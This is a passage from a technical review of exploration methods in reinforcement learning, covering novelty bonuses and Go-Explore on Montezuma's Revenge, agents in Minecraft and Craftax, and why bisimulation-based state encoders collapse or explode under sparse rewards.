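The bonus in RND works best if future bonuses still count after a game ends. If the value of future novelty drops to zero at "game over", a learner has reason to avoid a risky jump into an unseen room. Burda and colleagues therefore summed future bonuses across episodes, but summed game rewards only within each episode. If game rewards also carried over, a learner could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat. The network estimated the two sums separately and added them.

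With this version of the bonus and no rewards from the game, four out of five runs had a best return of 6,700 points, and one run explored 21 rooms. A learner can get far into the game on intrinsic reward alone because picking up keys and opening doors leads to new rooms.

A novelty bonus is not potential-based, so it can change which behaviour is best. Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably obtain, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. The researchers suggest that the agent keeps earning a bonus for such moments because they are hard to survive and so remain rare in its past experience.

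The first level also poses a problem that a bonus of this kind does little to solve. The level has six doors and four keys, each key opens one door, and reaching the end requires opening two doors at the far side. The player therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. The RND agent rarely discovered this, so it seldom finished the level, and it usually found 22 rooms at most. In Pitfall!, another Atari game, it found no positive reward, while people average 6,464 points.

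### Returning first and exploring afterwards

An exploration bonus rewards the learner for reaching new places, but it fades as the learner visits them. If the learner leaves a promising corridor, there may be too little bonus left to draw it back, and if it does try to return, its own random actions may kill it on the way. Go-Explore (Ecoffet et al., 2019) separates returning to a place from exploring onward from it.

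The algorithm groups similar game states into cells and keeps an archive with the best known route to each. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), which borrows the method for finding failures in other systems, gives a clear account of the loop:

1. Pick a cell from the archive.
2. Return to it by repeating the stored actions exactly.
3. Explore from there.
4. Add every new cell to the archive, and replace an old entry if the new route to it scores higher or is shorter.

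In the first step, the search favours less familiar cells. *TopoExplore* (2026), which adds another score based on the shape of the explored region, lists the factors in the Go-Explore rule: how often the algorithm has chosen the cell, how often it has seen the cell, how often it has chosen the cell since that cell last led to something new, and whether neighbouring cells are already in the archive. Once the search has found a good route, a robustification phase trains a policy to imitate that route and cope with small deviations from it.

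The program can return to a cell by restoring a saved state of the simulator or, if the game is deterministic, by replaying the recorded actions from the start. If the search always continues from the newest cell, restoring needs two tries on average at each position of the 20-step lock, so it opens the lock in about 40 moves. With replay, each try at position k takes k moves to get there and one more to test, for a total of 420 moves. Random play needs 2.1 million. Most of the gain therefore comes from not having to rediscover the first part of the route, and restoring saves a further factor of ten. In a large world with short episodes, replay can leave no time to explore, a problem that restoring avoids.

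On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points with cells made from shrunken images of the screen. When the researchers defined the cells by game knowledge, such as the player's position, the room and the keys in hand, the average rose above 650,000. Both results relied on restoring saved states during exploration, which a physical robot or a player at an ordinary console cannot do. *First return, then explore* (2020) also presented a version that does not need to restore states because it trains a policy to travel back to the chosen cell.

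Never Give Up, which DeepMind presented in 2020, tackles the fading bonus without restoring anything. It keeps a memory of the current episode and empties it when the next one begins, so a room that the learner has seen in a thousand earlier games counts as new again. The bonus is

min(max(α, 1), 5) / (√Σᵢ K(φ(x), φᵢ) + c)

Here φ(x) are the features of the current observation, φᵢ are the most similar features in the episode's memory, K is a similarity that approaches 1 for close matches, and c is a small constant. The square root acts as a soft version of the √N in 1/√N. The factor α comes from RND's error and multiplies the bonus by up to five for observations that are also unfamiliar across all of training. The encoder φ learns by predicting which action led from one observation to the next. Things that the learner's actions don't influence, such as static, help little with this prediction,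 so the encoder tends not to represent them, which gives some protection against noise.

Never Give Up trains a family of policies that weigh the bonus differently. Its successor, Agent57, uses separate networks to estimate the values of the bonus and the game reward, and learns which policy to use at each stage of training. In 2020 it became the first system to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, though it needed tens of billions of frames.

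| Method | Points on Montezuma's Revenge | Frames | Restores saved states | Game knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 2 billion | No | No |
| DQN variant with pseudo-counts | 6,600 in one run | 100 million | No | No |
| PPO with next-observation errors | 400 | 2 billion | No | No |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | 2 billion | No | No |
| PPO with RND, 1,024 parallel games | 10,070 | 16 billion | No | No |
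| Go-Explore | Over 43,000 | Billions | Yes | No |
| Go-Explore with designed cells | Over 650,000 | Billions | Yes | Yes |
| Agent57 | About 9,400 | Tens of billions | No | No |
| Average human | 4,753 | | | |

The results in these rows are not directly comparable, because Go-Explore, which leads by a wide margin, had an advantage that the other methods lacked, and the pseudo-count result used a twentieth as many frames as RND.

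### One game is thin evidence

By 2019, researchers had reported progress on Montezuma's Revenge with so many methods that it was unclear how much they had learned about exploration in general. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared several exploration bonuses in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They used the same learner throughout, a descendant of DQN called Rainbow, and changed only the bonus. They tested on Montezuma's Revenge, on all seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore, and on easier games.

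In this setting, the newer bonuses gave no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or on the hard games, and on easier games they sometimes did worse than epsilon-greedy exploration. A revised version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), found higher scores on Montezuma's Revenge but no meaningful advantage over epsilon-greedy on the hard games as a whole, even with more training data. Taïga and colleagues suspected that changes to the learner's architecture explained much of the reported progress. Later work on regularising a network's features also raised Montezuma scores.

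RND's own results fit this objection about halfway. With PPO as the learner in both cases, the average was higher with the bonus in four of six hard games, though only slightly in Gravitar:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
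| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The jump from 0 to 1,859 on Venture is hard to attribute to architecture, since both learners had the same one apart from what the bonus needed. But the bonus raised scores little or not at all on Gravitar, Solaris and Pitfall!, and scores on two of these games remained far below human level. A bonus evidently helps some learners on some games. The studies used different learners and different amounts of data, and either difference could account for part of the disagreement.

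Results on Montezuma's Revenge are also noisy. When Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten runs instead of five, they got a markedly different average. They attributed this partly to single choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or right, which can determine the outcome of an entire run. Comparisons based on few runs of this game are therefore not very reliable. Researchers have nevertheless continued to use both the game and RND. For example, *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) trained its Montezuma agents with PPO and an RND bonus.

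### Survival games with many small goals

Researchers have since turned to survival games, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters in a world that is different every time, so a fixed sequence of actions or a fixed archive of routes is useless. These games are long, but their designers usually add rewards along the way.

Finding a diamond became the standard goal in Minecraft because the player must first make a series of tools, using each to get the materials for the next. DreamerV3, a learning algorithm from DeepMind, was the first to collect diamonds without being shown how to play, as Scientific American reported in *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*. DreamerV3 uses its experience in the game to train a world model, a network that predicts how the game will continue and what reward will follow. It then trains its policy only on continuations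 that this model generates. In each episode, it received a reward of 1 the first time it reached each of twelve milestones, which ranged from collecting a log to making an iron pickaxe and finally obtaining a diamond.

The milestone rewards make exploration easier. If the learner in the 20-step lock got a reward for reaching each new position and learned each correct move from one success, it would need two tries per position. It would open the lock in about 420 moves, the same as Go-Explore with replay. DreamerV3's success in collecting diamonds is therefore strong evidence that a learner can master a long chain of skills, but much weaker evidence that it could find a single reward at the end of one.

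Craftax, a fast two-dimensional game with elements of Minecraft, has the same structure on a larger scale. Each of its 67 achievements gives a reward the first time the player unlocks it in an episode. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Daphne Cornelisse (2026) measured how many achievements a beginner can reach by accident by running a randomly initialised network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. The network easily made a wooden pickaxe, but it placed a stone in about one episode in 100 and entered the dungeon in about four in 1,000. It never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements.

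Even so, a policy that Cornelisse trained from scratch with PPO reached a return of 162, or 71 per cent of the maximum, after 20 billion steps. It made armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to the sixth level of the dungeon, two levels above the final boss. The early achievements make this possible because each one the policy masters brings others within a few lucky actions. A learner that starts with 14 achievements in range therefore doesn't have to find the other 53 through its initial random play.

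### What more data can do

Researchers have tested methods on Craftax-Classic, an easier version of Craftax, with very different amounts of experience. *Craftax* (2024) reports that PPO with a memory reached about 90 per cent of the maximum reward in a billion steps. It reliably unlocked nearly every achievement except collecting diamonds, which it did some of the time, and eating a plant, which it almost never did. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained a learner with a world model for only a million steps. It reached 69.66 per cent, compared with 53.2 per cent for DreamerV3 and 65.0 per cent for human players.

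A world model can replace a great deal of raw experience when the agent can reach rewards. It may not help the agent find the first one, because a model that has seen no reward can't predict where one is.

More data also helped RND on Montezuma's Revenge. With 32 games running in parallel, a policy with memory averaged 7,570 points after 1.6 billion frames. Increasing this to 1,024 games and about 16 billion frames raised the average by a third, to 10,070. The extra play did little to solve the problem of saving keys.

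A learner may also stop improving because of a problem other than exploration. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues examined plateaus in PPO's learning curves in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*. PPO collects a batch of experience and then makes many small updates on it. They found that, in some settings, the loss estimated from each batch gradually becomes a poor approximation of the objective the policy should improve. More parallel environments gave better estimates, and their learner kept improving long after an earlier one had levelled off at five billion steps. Someone who saw only the earlier curve might well have blamed a lack of exploration.

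Exploration bonuses can still help when the game's reward is missing. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) trained PPO on Craftax-Classic with no task reward, using a bonus based on learned representations of how states follow one another in time. The agent unlocked more achievements than random play and than agents trained with RND or either of two other bonuses. This tests exploration more cleanly than a score on the full game, because no milestone rewards guide the agent from one skill to the next.

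### Knowing the game beforehand

The remaining way to shorten a search is to use some knowledge of the answer. Go-Explore made modest use of such knowledge when its cells were designed around the features of the screen that matter, and its average score rose by a factor of about 15. Language models can supply such knowledge without a designer for each game. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had language models write variations of the Craftax world as program code, so that a learner could practise on challenges suited to its current skill.

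In October 2026, a team at Google DeepMind beat Minecraft without training agents on it. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent into a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents acted by writing short programs, and they shared notes and talked through the game's chat. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

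Reaching the dragon from the start takes thirteen interdependent steps across three worlds. A learner that began with random actions and was rewarded only for defeating the dragon would in practice never receive that reward. The four agents did not need to search this way, because their model had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data and could set itself the intermediate goals that DreamerV3's designers had supplied as rewards. Within two hours, the team had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the next world. One agent then estimated the position of the underground stronghold that holds the final portal, with an error of 43 metres, by throwing two objects that fly towards it, recording their paths and calculating where the lines crossed.

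The agents' interface also removed much of the difficulty. Mineflayer, the software library they played through, gave them the exact blocks and creatures nearby, including blocks behind solid rock, and a plugin planned their walking routes. DreamerV3 had to work from images. The DeepMind team played on the Easy setting and reported a single run.

The agents still needed trial and error despite their prior knowledge. The fight with the dragon took nearly 14 of the 27 hours, and the dragon killed them 69 times. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring its health. It took until about 21 hours into the run for one agent to point this out and work out how to reach the crystals by stacking dirt. The agents wrote such lessons in a shared memory, so one failure could change the behaviour of all four at once, whereas a network trained on reward would have needed many repetitions.

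Results with other models and set-ups vary. Faldor and colleagues mention a Claude Opus 5 agent that had already killed the dragon on the Normal setting in September 2026, using 37 high-level tools written for the game. Tom's Hardware reported that GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier system in a 141-hour test that same month, but did not finish and spent several hours farming potatoes after an explosion (*'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*). None of these runs shows how such an agent would do in a game its training data doesn't cover, where it would have to discover for itself which steps lead to the goal.

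## State encoders trained on reward differences, and why they collapse, 2019 to 2021

A learner that has not yet found a useful reward still needs an encoder that keeps different states distinguishable. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed encoders that learn directly from differences in reward. These encoders were good at ignoring irrelevant details, but when rewards hardly differed, training pushed the features of all states together.

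### Why an encoder should ignore most of what it receives

A car's camera records clouds, buildings and the colours of other vehicles, and almost none of this affects how the car should steer. A common way to train an encoder is reconstruction, in which a second network learns to rebuild the image from the encoder's features. The encoder then has to store the clouds, because leaving them out of the rebuilt image counts as an error. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, argued that such details can distract a learner. The problem is less visible in Atari games, where most of what changes on the screen matters to the player.

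A detail is relevant if it affects the current reward or something that will affect a later reward. In driving, the distance to the car in front is relevant because it helps determine whether there will be a crash, but that car's colour is not. An encoder that keeps only relevant details gives a sunny road and a cloudy one the same features, so what the policy learns on one carries over to the other.

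Testing whether a detail affects the reward only works if rewards differ. If every reward is the same, no detail affects it, so an encoder that applies the test correctly discards everything.

### An encoder that maps every state to one point

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, trained an encoder φ together with two prediction networks. One network, R̄, predicts the reward from the features and the action. The other, P̄, predicts the features of the next state. If each action has a single outcome, the two losses are

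L_R = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = ‖φ(s′) − P̄(φ(s), a)‖

Training can reduce the second loss either by improving the prediction or by making the features easier to predict. Suppose every reward equals c. Let the encoder output 0 for every state, let R̄ always predict c, and let P̄ always predict 0. Then L_R = |c − c| = 0 and L_P = ‖0 − 0‖ = 0. Both losses are as low as possible, but the encoder cannot distinguish any two states.

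An encoder that keeps the entire state can also reach zero loss here, so the losses allow collapse but don't require it. In practice, training easily reaches the collapsed solution. Gelada and colleagues built a small environment called DonutWorld, in which an agent observes 32 by 32 pixel images, moves around a circular track and is rewarded for the angle it covers clockwise. Early in training, the features of all states went to nearly zero, which made L_P tiny but left L_R high. After a few thousand training steps, the encoder began to separate positions on the track, because this lowered L_R by more than it raised L_P. With a constant reward, separating positions would not have lowered L_R.

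On Atari games, the encoder did not recover. When the researchers trained it on these two losses alone, its features collapsed to zero for every state, even though the games gave rewards. They enlarged each training batch from 32 moves to 100 to include more varied rewards, but this was not enough. They had to add a reconstruction loss before the learner matched a baseline whose encoder had fixed random weights. An encoder can therefore collapse even when rewards vary, if the reward loss is too weak to counteract the transition loss.

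The two losses worked much better as auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions the network makes from the same features. Gelada and colleagues added them to C51, a descendant of DQN whose own value loss also trained the encoder, and scores rose in most of 60 games. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best average score rose from 15 to 771. Scores fell in two other games with rare rewards, from 1,190 to 755 in Venture and from 28,694 to 11,224 in Private Eye.

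*DeepMDP* also proves that if both losses are zero for every state and action, two states with different values never share the same features, provided that the policy's values vary smoothly with the features. This would rule out harmful collapse. It is consistent with the constant-reward example, because a constant reward in a task that never ends gives every state the same value. In a game with sparse rewards, however, the learner can measure its losses only on the states it visits. The guarantee for this case is weaker for states the policy rarely visits, so it offers little protection against collapse in the unexplored rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

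### A distance between states

To define exactly when two states behave alike, researchers borrowed the concept of bisimilarity from the theory of computation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. In the Atari game Asteroids, the colours of the asteroids can vary at random without affecting play, so two screens that differ only in these colours are bisimilar. But the definition is all-or-nothing, so two states whose rewards differ by a thousandth count as no more alike than two with nothing in common.

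Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they had first presented in 2004, replaced this yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In its general form it is

d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = maxₐ [c_R |R(sᵢ, a) − R(sⱼ, a)| + c_T W(d)(P(sᵢ, a), P(sⱼ, a))]

The first term compares the immediate rewards, and the second compares the distributions of next states, P(sᵢ, a) and P(sⱼ, a). The weight c_T lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a discount factor. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has a single outcome, W is the distance between the two next states. The definition is recursive, but because c_T is below 1, it has exactly one solution, which can be found by starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly.

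The maximum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous, such as the forces of a robot's motors. It also counts differences that appear only after actions no sensible policy would take. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, therefore tied the metric to the behaviour of one policy π. The on-policy bisimulation metric is

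d_π(sᵢ, sⱼ) = c_R |rᵢ − rⱼ| + c_T W(d_π)(P_π(sᵢ), P_π(sⱼ))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the expected rewards under π, and P_π gives the distribution of next states under π.

The three-cell corridor with a reward of 1 at the bottom exit shows the difference between the two versions. With c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, the distances are:

| Pair of cells | On-policy, always going up | On-policy, always going down | Maximum over actions |
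|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom and middle | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Middle and top | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Bottom and top | 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

For the first pair, the bottom and middle cells, moving down earns 1 from the bottom cell and 0 from the middle cell, which adds 1 to the distance. The learner that started in the bottom cell has then left the corridor, while the one that started in the middle cell is now in the bottom cell and earns 1 on its next move, which adds another 0.9. A policy that always goes up leaves by the top exit without earning anything, so all cells are equivalent under that policy.

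The metric is useful because it bounds how much the values of two states can differ. If c_T is at least the discount factor γ, then c_R |V(sᵢ) − V(sⱼ)| is at most d_π(sᵢ, sⱼ). States that are close under the metric therefore have similar values, and a learner loses little by treating them alike.

### Training features to match the distance

Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder so that the distance between two feature vectors approximates the on-policy metric. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), repeats these steps:

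1. Act in the environment and store each move with its reward.
2. Draw a batch of stored moves, and shuffle a copy of it to form random pairs.
3. Update the policy and the value estimates with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions that favours policies with some randomness.
4. Update the encoder with the loss below.
5. Update a dynamics model, which predicts the next features from the current features and the action.

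With z = φ(s), the encoder's loss for a pair of moves is

J(φ) = (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW₂(P̂(z̄ᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(z̄ⱼ, aⱼ)))²

The first term is the current distance between the two feature vectors, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The other two terms form the target. P̂ is the dynamics model, and W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for the Gaussian distributions P̂ outputs. The bars mark features that training treats as fixed, much as temporal-difference learning treats its target. If two rewards differ by 1 and the predicted next features are 2 apart, the target distance at γ = 0.99 is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. The loss corresponds to c_R = 1 and c_T = γ. SAC's value loss also trains the encoder.

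DBC worked as intended when rewards were frequent. Its designers tested it on nine simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which the learner observed through images. On plain backgrounds, a method that uses reconstruction generally did best. When unrelated video clips played behind the robot, DBC did substantially better than the other methods. In a highway simulation, it drove an average of 179 metres per episode after 100,000 training steps, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for a learner that used DeepMDP. The highway reward depended on progress, steering and collisions at every step, so the encoder had many reward differences to learn from.

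The encoder's selectivity limits its use for other tasks. Features learned for a walking robot also worked for standing and running, but Zhang and colleagues expected them to be useless for picking up objects, which do not affect a walking reward. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) makes the more general point that bisimulation features may omit information the learner needs for control if the reward is not expressive enough.

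### How reward differences limit the distances

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong worked out how far apart the on-policy metric can place states. Let Δ be the largest difference between the expected rewards of any two states under the current policy, and let D be the largest distance between any two states. The Wasserstein term cannot exceed D, because no probability ever has to move farther than that. For every pair of states, then,

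d_π(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ c_R Δ + c_T D

This also holds for the states that are farthest apart, so D ≤ c_R Δ + c_T D, and therefore

D ≤ c_R Δ/(1 − c_T)

If the current policy never receives a reward, Δ is zero and so is every distance, whatever the environment looks like.

The second result concerns the average distance and gives an equality instead of a bound. It assumes that the policy visits states with stable long-run frequencies and that each state has a single successor under the policy. The metric then reduces to

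d_π(sᵢ, sⱼ) = c_R |rᵢ − rⱼ| + c_T d_π(s′ᵢ, s′ⱼ)

Draw two states independently from those that the policy visits in the long run, and let m be their average distance. After one move, their successors are again two independent draws from the same long-run frequencies, so their average distance is also m. The average of |rᵢ − rⱼ| is the reward dispersion. Averaging both sides therefore gives m = c_R × dispersion + c_T m, or

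m = c_R/(1 − c_T) × dispersion

If moves have random outcomes, this becomes an upper limit. The Wasserstein distance matches the two sets of successors to make the average distance between pairs as small as possible, so it cannot exceed the average distance when they are paired independently. Randomness can therefore only bring states closer together on average.

If c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.99, the multiplier is 100. If one visited state in a thousand gives a reward of 1, the dispersion is about 0.002 and the average distance between states is about 0.2, although the reward range would allow distances of up to 100.

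The metric also separates the states unevenly, which this average does not show. Suppose the thousand states form a ring, and the policy moves around it one state at a time. The rewarded state is about 1 away from a state 500 moves before it, but two states that are 500 and 600 moves before the reward are only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ + 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.009 apart. The learner can therefore tell whether the reward is near, but the metric gives it almost no help in distinguishing states far from the reward. The bound on the largest distance does not show this problem, because a single rewarded state is enough to make Δ equal to 1 and the bound 100.

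Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested the equality on a sparse-reward version of CartPole with c_T = 0.5. During training, the ratio of average feature distance to reward dispersion settled at the predicted value.

DBC is also more prone to collapse than the earlier methods. When every reward is zero, a value loss permits identical features but does not push features together. The DeepMDP losses are zero for a collapsed encoder, but also for some useful ones. In DBC, when every reward is the same, the target distance between two states is γ times the distance between their next states. If the dynamics model is accurate and the encoder matches these targets, the largest distance D must satisfy D ≤ γD. Since γ is less than 1, D must be zero, so successful training collapses the encoder.

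### Accurate for one policy and harmful for the next

The distance of zero between the three cells is correct, because the policy that always goes up the corridor gets no reward from any of them. Mapping all three to a single point would be adequate if the learner only had to predict this policy's returns.

An encoder that merges states can prevent the learner from improving its policy. In Mountain Car, the car builds up momentum by pushing left while it rolls left and right while it rolls right. If the encoder has merged the two directions of movement, the policy has to treat them alike and can match the car's direction only by chance. The car then rarely reaches the flag, so the learner rarely receives the reward that would train the encoder to separate the two directions.

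Zhang and colleagues had proved that the metric converges to the best policy's metric, but only by assuming that the policy keeps improving. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong objected that this assumption may be too strong, because the policy's improvement depends on the encoder. The collapse need not be permanent, because if the policy happens to find a reward, some targets become positive and training starts to pull the features apart. Even then, the average distance grows only in proportion to the dispersion.

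The version of the metric that maximises over actions avoids this dependence on the policy. In the corridor, the bottom and middle cells are 1.9 apart even while the learner always goes up, because going down would have different results in the two cells. However, computing the exact metric requires the environment's true rewards. A learner that has never moved down from the bottom cell has not found the reward there, so it cannot calculate this distance from its own experience.

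### Features that grow without limit

The same loss can also drive features too far apart. The target for each distance depends on the dynamics model's predictions, which can be wrong. Suppose the model always predicts that the next features of two states will be 5 per cent farther apart than their current features. With identical rewards and c_T = 0.99, the target is then 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395 times the current distance. If the encoder reaches its target each time, the distance is about 48 times as large after 100 rounds. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this embedding explosion.

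The exact metric cannot grow in this way, because the successors of two states are themselves states, and no two states are farther apart than D. A dynamics model has no such limit, since it can predict feature vectors that correspond to no real state. The remedy is to impose the limit directly. Let R_max and R_min be the highest and lowest possible rewards. After each calculation, the method shrinks any feature vector whose length exceeds

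c_R (R_max − R_min)/(2(1 − c_T))

and does the same to the dynamics model's predictions. With rewards between 0 and 1, c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.99, the maximum length is 50. Two vectors can then be at most 100 apart, which is also the largest distance that the metric allows. This limit leaves every correct solution available, but it does nothing against collapse, because a vector of zeros also satisfies it.

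Sparse rewards probably also make explosion more likely. When the reward term is close to zero, the target consists almost entirely of the dynamics model's prediction, so the data provide little to correct the target's scale. On CartPole with rare rewards, the features of standard DBC exploded. With the norm limit, they stayed stable and the learner reached the maximum return. This explosion was the clearest measured failure of DBC under sparse rewards, although the theory predicts that an encoder that has learned the metric accurately will collapse.

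A lower c_T also helped. On the same task, DBC with c_R = c_T = 0.5 was much more robust than with c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.99. In theory, this change has a high price, because the metric then largely ignores rewards that are more than a few steps away. With γ = 0.99, the guarantee on value differences acquires an extra term of

2(γ − c_T)/((1 − γ)(1 − c_T)) = 196

With rewards between 0 and 1, values can differ by at most 100, so the guarantee no longer rules out any possible difference in value. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong suggest that the features may still contain long-term information because the value loss, which uses the full discount factor, also trains the encoder.

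### Two signals against collapse

To prevent collapse, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added two sources of information that do not depend on the environment's reward. The first is an intrinsic reward based on the error of the dynamics model:

r_I = min(R_cap, η‖φ̂ − φ(s′)‖²/(2n))

Here φ̂ is the model's prediction of the next features, n is the number of features, η sets the strength of the bonus, and R_cap limits it (to 0.1 in the simpler control tasks). Besides encouraging exploration, the bonus gives different rewards to states with different prediction errors, which raises the dispersion.

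The bonus can help prevent a collapse, but it cannot be relied on to reverse one, because the learner computes it from the encoder's features. If the encoder has already mapped every state to one point, the dynamics model can predict that point perfectly, and the bonus disappears.

The second addition is inverse dynamics, the kind of task on which Never Give Up trained its encoder. A small network takes the features of two consecutive states and predicts the action that led from one to the other. The loss is the average absolute error of the predicted action, and it is used to train the encoder as well as the network. If all states had the same features, the network would always predict the same action. The encoder therefore has to keep some information about how actions change the state, whatever the reward is, but it can still ignore random noise or a background video.

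Inverse dynamics does not guarantee that the features contain everything a task needs. For example, suppose an encoder numbers the cells of a long corridor and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 3. Its features are always enough to tell a step forwards from a step backwards, but they are the same for every third cell. In DBC, the metric loss and the value loss can teach the encoder to distinguish these cells, but only once there are rewards to learn from. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) tried to fix the metric itself by using differences between predicted rewards.

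### Experiments with rare rewards and distractors

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested these changes on tasks with rare rewards and distractors. In the simpler tasks, they added distractors by appending random numbers to the state. They ran each method ten times, with a different random seed each time.

In a sparse version of CartPole, episodes end under the usual rules, but the agent earns a reward only while the pole is within 0.12 degrees of vertical, 1 per cent of the usual range. Agents trained on this reward were tested on the ordinary task. Without distractors, SAC solved the task and standard DBC struggled, but the norm limit alone brought DBC up to SAC's level. With random numbers added as distractors, SAC failed too, while DBC with the norm limit and the intrinsic reward still succeeded. At the highest noise level, with three random numbers for every real one, only the versions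 with both changes solved the task, and inverse dynamics made learning slightly more stable.

The rewards in the continuous version of Mountain Car were already sparse, so the researchers added only the random numbers. DBC needed the intrinsic reward to solve the task, but with that reward and no norm limit it was unstable and never succeeded. Adding the limit let it solve the task, and adding inverse dynamics made learning faster and steadier. At the highest noise level, every method struggled, but DBC with all three changes did significantly better than the rest.

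In sparse CartPole, the wobbling pole sometimes passes through vertical, so even an untrained agent collects some rewards, and the task mainly tests whether the encoder can use them. In Mountain Car, an untrained agent may never reach the flag, so exploration matters more. The comparison did not include SAC with the same intrinsic reward, so the advantage over SAC on Mountain Car may come from better exploration rather than from the metric.

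The larger experiments used images from two tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, with five seeds each. In one, a two-legged cheetah must run, and the reward is frequent. In the other, a cart must swing up a hanging pole, and the reward is sparse. The researchers ran both tasks with plain backgrounds and with natural videos as distractors.

| Task | Distractors | Standard DBC | SAC | DBC with the changes |
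|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse CartPole | None | Struggled | Solved it | Solved it |
| Sparse CartPole | Random numbers | Struggled | Failed | Solved it |
| Mountain Car | None or moderate noise | Failed | Failed | Solved it |
| Cheetah run | None | Well below the others | Slightly the best | Slightly below SAC |
| Cheetah run | Video | Well below the changed version | Learned more slowly | Learned fastest |
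| Sparse swing-up | None | Struggled | Competitive | Competitive |
| Sparse swing-up | Video | No progress | Started learning later | Learned |

Results on a sparse version of Pendulum, in which the learner earns a reward only while a swinging pole is nearly upright, fit the theory less well. Standard DBC did about as well as the improved version, and both did much better than SAC when many random numbers were added. Sparse rewards therefore do not always make DBC fail, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong did not establish in advance how rare rewards must be before it does.

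The researchers also had to tune the strengths of the intrinsic reward and of inverse dynamics by hand for each group of tasks, and both ranged from 0.1 to 20. Sometimes all the feature vectors ended up close to the maximum permitted length, which the researchers took as a sign that a better form of normalisation might exist. On the image tasks, each step took about 0.07 seconds with all the changes, compared with 0.05 for standard DBC and 0.03 for SAC. A small advantage over SAC in the number of steps could therefore disappear when measured in computing time.

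Without distractors, SAC learned sparse CartPole and the sparse swing-up task well, using no metric and receiving the same rare rewards as DBC. Since DBC is built on SAC, rare rewards alone cannot explain why DBC struggled on these tasks. The more likely cause is the metric loss that DBC adds, which ties the features to reward differences and to the dynamics model's predictions.

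## Value networks whose features shrink to zero without reward, 2021 to 2022

Temporal-difference learning can make the features of all states alike and then shrink them to zero, even without a metric loss like DBC's. Lyle and Rowland showed this in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021). In their model, it happens when a network makes many predictions from the same features and receives no reward.

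### Many predictions of zero

The model writes the value estimates as V = Φw. Φ is a table with one row for each state, which holds that state's features. The vector w contains the weights of the output layer, or head, that turns features into a value. Let P be the matrix of probabilities with which the current policy moves from each state to each other state, and let R be the list of expected rewards. The temporal-difference errors of all states are then

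δ = R + γPΦw − Φw

Training reduces half the squared error while treating the target as fixed. In continuous time, the features and the weights change at the rates

dΦ/dt = α δwᵀ and dw/dt = β Φᵀδ

where α and β are their learning rates. If no state gives a reward, δ equals −(I − γP)Φw, where I is the identity matrix, and the features follow

dΦ/dt = −α(I − γP)Φwwᵀ

Now give the network M heads that all predict the same value, and add up their effects on the features. Draw every weight at random with mean 0 and variance 1/M, and never train it. When M is large, the sum of the matrices wwᵀ approaches I. Each diagonal entry adds M squares that average 1/M, and the products off the diagonal have random signs and cancel. With α = 1, this leaves

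dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ, so Φ(t) = exp(−t(I − γP))Φ(0)

Training moves the features of each state towards the average features of the states that follow it, multiplied by the discount factor γ. The averaging makes the features of neighbouring states more alike, and multiplying by γ shrinks all features a little. When γ is close to 1, the features become alike much faster than they shrink.

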